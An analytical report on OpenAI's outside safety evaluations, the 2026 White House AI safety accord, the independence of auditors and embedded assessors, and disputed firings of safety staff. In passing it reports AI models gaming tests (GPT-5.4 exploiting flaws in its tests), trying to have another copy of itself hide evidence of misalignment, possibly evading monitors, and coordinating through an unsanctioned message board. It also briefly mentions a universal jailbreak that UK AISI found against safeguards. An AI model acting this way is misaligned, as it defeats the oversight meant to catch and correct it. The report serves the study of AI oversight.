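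*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page text. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all the groups and oversee the response.

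The third layer differs substantially from the earlier promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised that outsiders would help test its models, and in Seoul it promised to explain what part they played. Under the Accord, an outsider should assess the company's own safety measures. Most of the work described in the November post would not meet that standard, because a group can measure a model's hacking ability accurately without learning whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch an attack. UK AISI's work on the biological safeguards comes closer.

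The Accord is no more binding than its predecessors. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for someone to come in and get into them, although the agreement relies on outside assessors.

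The text does not specify who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound and applies equally to the 2023 and Seoul texts.

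A week before the signing, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems they find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria that third parties can use to check whether AI systems meet standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. Common criteria would make reports easier to compare, but the criteria would carry more weight if the companies being assessed had a smaller part in writing them.

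The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after the six companies met its AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

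Strangely, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would presumably check. Those standards are internal, so each company can choose how demanding they are. Hiring the auditor early could be useful if the auditor gets to criticise the draft standards, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to write, which is close to the conflict Desai describes.

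OpenAI says its embedded assessments, which it announced on 16 November, carry out its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) calls this plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessments fit the third layer better than ordinary model testing does. Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working covertly against its developers, and METR is to look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

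The programme only partly fits the Accord, however. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, while the Accord's controls also cover biological and chemical risks and models in public use. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like technical help than an audit. The Accord sets no minimum for access, so the programme could satisfy it even with access that NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes as much more restrictive than chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

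It is also unclear whether the four groups count towards the 31 December deadline. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the later White House list mentions only an auditor. METR is an evaluator, and OpenAI cannot really hire it because it takes no payment for its evaluations. If the administration reads its list loosely, OpenAI may already have met the requirement. On a stricter reading, OpenAI still has to appoint someone to examine its controls as a whole.

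## How independent the testing is

The groups that test OpenAI's models generally choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. But OpenAI decides what they can see, and it can legally block part of what they publish. Independence can mean control over the questions, access, funding or published report, and a tester may have one without the others.

Little of the published comment on the independence of the testing addresses the November 2025 post itself. Testers have mostly described the conditions of particular evaluations, while critics have focused on the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced a year later. Doubts about independence are widespread, though. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that many questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

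### Who chooses the questions

In the post, OpenAI calls independent evaluation "open-ended testing". METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published the same day, largely fits that description. METR chose which dangers to study, and picked two from its GPT-5 evaluation, a sharp acceleration of AI research and models that copy themselves. It also considered later models. From its own measurements, it projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it judged that even 20 hours would be too short to pose a catastrophic risk from either danger.

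METR also decides how to score its tests. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators presents METR's scoring of GPT-5.4 as an example of good practice. A first count put the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but METR's reviewers lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after finding that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

Testers have less control when they attack a model's safeguards. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against hacking misuse, it used malicious queries supplied by OpenAI. It devised its own attack and found a universal jailbreak that worked across those queries, but a tester who works from the developer's list can't easily tell whether something important is missing from it. The gpt-oss review was even more restricted, because OpenAI's guidelines limited what the reviewers could recommend.

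The playbook also gives OpenAI some influence over method. In it, OpenAI asks testers to state exactly what claim they are testing, how much computing power they used and how they checked for cheating or refusals. A good evaluator would do most of this anyway. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should assess misalignment, the subject where its guidance would be most contentious.

### Who controls access

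Choosing its own questions helps a tester little if it lacks the access to answer them. This is partly why METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not assess whether the model might sabotage work at OpenAI, a risk METR had assessed for GPT-5. METR thought a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with OpenAI. It also found it harder than before to define which kinds of sabotage to cover.

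An earlier complaint was that testers had too little time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But when o3 came out, METR said it had tested the model for a relatively short time and only with simple agent setups, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR had longer with GPT-5, but short testing periods still occurred after that, as when Apollo Research had a few days with GPT-6 Astra.

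A developer can also make a model look less capable, even unintentionally, by capping the computing power a tester can use. When UK AISI raised the budget for one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI cites this result and says evaluators should treat such scores as lower bounds.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 exposed a more basic problem, which is that the measurements behind its conclusions were poor. METR focused on what the model could do and did less to test its alignment, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach Critical, the level above High, for AI self-improvement. Besides the two time horizon estimates that counted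 cheating as failure or success, METR made a third that discarded the runs in which the model cheated. The third estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's faults were so visible. OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, it would probably also catch worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. It also credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, which would have pushed the model to hide its intentions.

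But METR would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, because the model might have learned to evade the monitors. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether a model has improved or is evading detection, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. This is a problem for the testing described in the November post, since a clean result from an outside test becomes weaker evidence of safety as models get better at recognising and avoiding scrutiny.

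Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have employee-level access. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work, but METR's findings point to a similar conclusion.

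OpenAI has sometimes given outsiders more access. For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, reconstructing events between 26 June and 13 July in which agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is launching a new model.

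### Who pays

METR is fairly independent financially because it accepts no payment for evaluations, although it benefits from free tokens. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four embedded assessors, has a similar arrangement. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff is paid for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and a workspace.

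Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. The company makes tools for interpreting the inner workings of AI models, and OpenAI has considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also backs Goodfire.

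Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is some evidence that it wants to stay independent, though its connection to Anthropic could bias it against OpenAI. Neither relationship shows that Goodfire's findings will be unreliable, but it should disclose both, as an accountant with similar ties to a client would normally be expected to do. OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

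### Who decides what the public reads

METR has been unusually direct about the limits of its independence. It says in a note at the start of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. The Sol report has the same note.

In the Sol report, METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to OpenAI's review, or make any other change it considered problematic. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore says the public should not interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

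METR still supports this kind of work. It thinks developers should be able to share specific technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and that developers can reasonably check a report for accidental disclosures. It calls the evaluation "an excellent step forward" and wants to explore how third-party evaluation might work without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

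This is a good argument for an experiment. Companies will probably share more with a group that cannot publish their secrets, and METR did learn about incidents that would otherwise have stayed inside OpenAI. The argument is weaker if governments or the public begin to rely on the results, as they might under the 2026 White House Accord.

METR's model evaluations have mostly been reassuring, so its good experience with OpenAI is also limited evidence of how the company would treat a damaging conclusion. The Hugging Face investigation was a harder test because it concerned a serious failure by OpenAI's own agents. In that case, the company's feedback affected emphasis and tone.

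### The move inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to bring independent evaluators into OpenAI. According to NPR, he promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. As Constantin reports, they centre on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. A safety case has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence is sound, whether its teams followed the conditions, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wants them to test its safeguards with partial knowledge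 of how they work, and under realistic operating conditions.

Assessing a safety case is a much larger role for outsiders than the one described in the 2025 post, because they can challenge OpenAI's reasons for believing that a model is safe. Most of the earlier testers could only add their own measurements. However, OpenAI kept much control over publication, since developers could request redactions and time to fix problems.

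The first agreements followed on 16 November. Each of the four groups has a different assignment.

| Assessor | Assignment | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
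| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Several models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought, unpublished tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models, which it analyses on its own platform |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards good results, can also teach it to cheat, so METR's assignment is well chosen. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the selected run and decide how to search for problems. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second project to test the company's monitoring.

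The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

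The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which did not specify the grounds on which OpenAI could refuse approval. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a right it regards as essential. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

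Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is severe because an important reason for placing assessors inside the company is that a model can cause harm before release. The public will not see the complete findings, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them, so someone other than the company's executives will see them.

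If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company and can then escalate to executives and the same committee. It can also approach the committee directly. This is a real improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which contained no route of appeal, but the last resort is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluators. Its announcement already covers access, payment, staff selection, redaction and appeals in some detail, so readers can judge fairly easily how independent the work will be. METR's notes on independence provide some of the same information. Readers could not compile a similar record for each group in the GPT-5 evaluations described in the 2025 post, because OpenAI did not say which testers worked under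 which contract terms or who accepted payment.

### What the critics say

Assessors' contact with employees is one of the main points of dispute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx said that employees can point out an assessor's blind spots. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

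Under its terms, Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

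OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides are largely right. The assessors will see training data, monitoring records and unpublished tests that earlier groups generally did not, and requiring them to confirm informal remarks could prevent mistakes. But the arrangement is not what Altman promised. The assessors can talk only to approved staff and cannot read their messages, limits that would make most employees' jobs hard and make investigating the company harder still. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.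 Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge and hopes it will lead to something stronger.

### The dismissals

A dispute about OpenAI's own safety staff makes the rules on employee contact more important. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, whom it accused of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack.

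The three published an open letter on 8 October. They denied mishandling sensitive information and said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be a normal part of the job, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch. They accused the company of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

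OpenAI rejected this the next day. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called their conduct a significant breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing what the researchers allegedly shared. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so clearly sympathizes with the researchers, but the concern about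 self-regulation does not depend on their being innocent.

Even if OpenAI acted properly, its employees may now be more cautious around outside assessors. The approved lists and formal statements could help by showing staff which conversations are safe. They also mean that an employee who wants to tell an assessor about a problem may have to let OpenAI know first.
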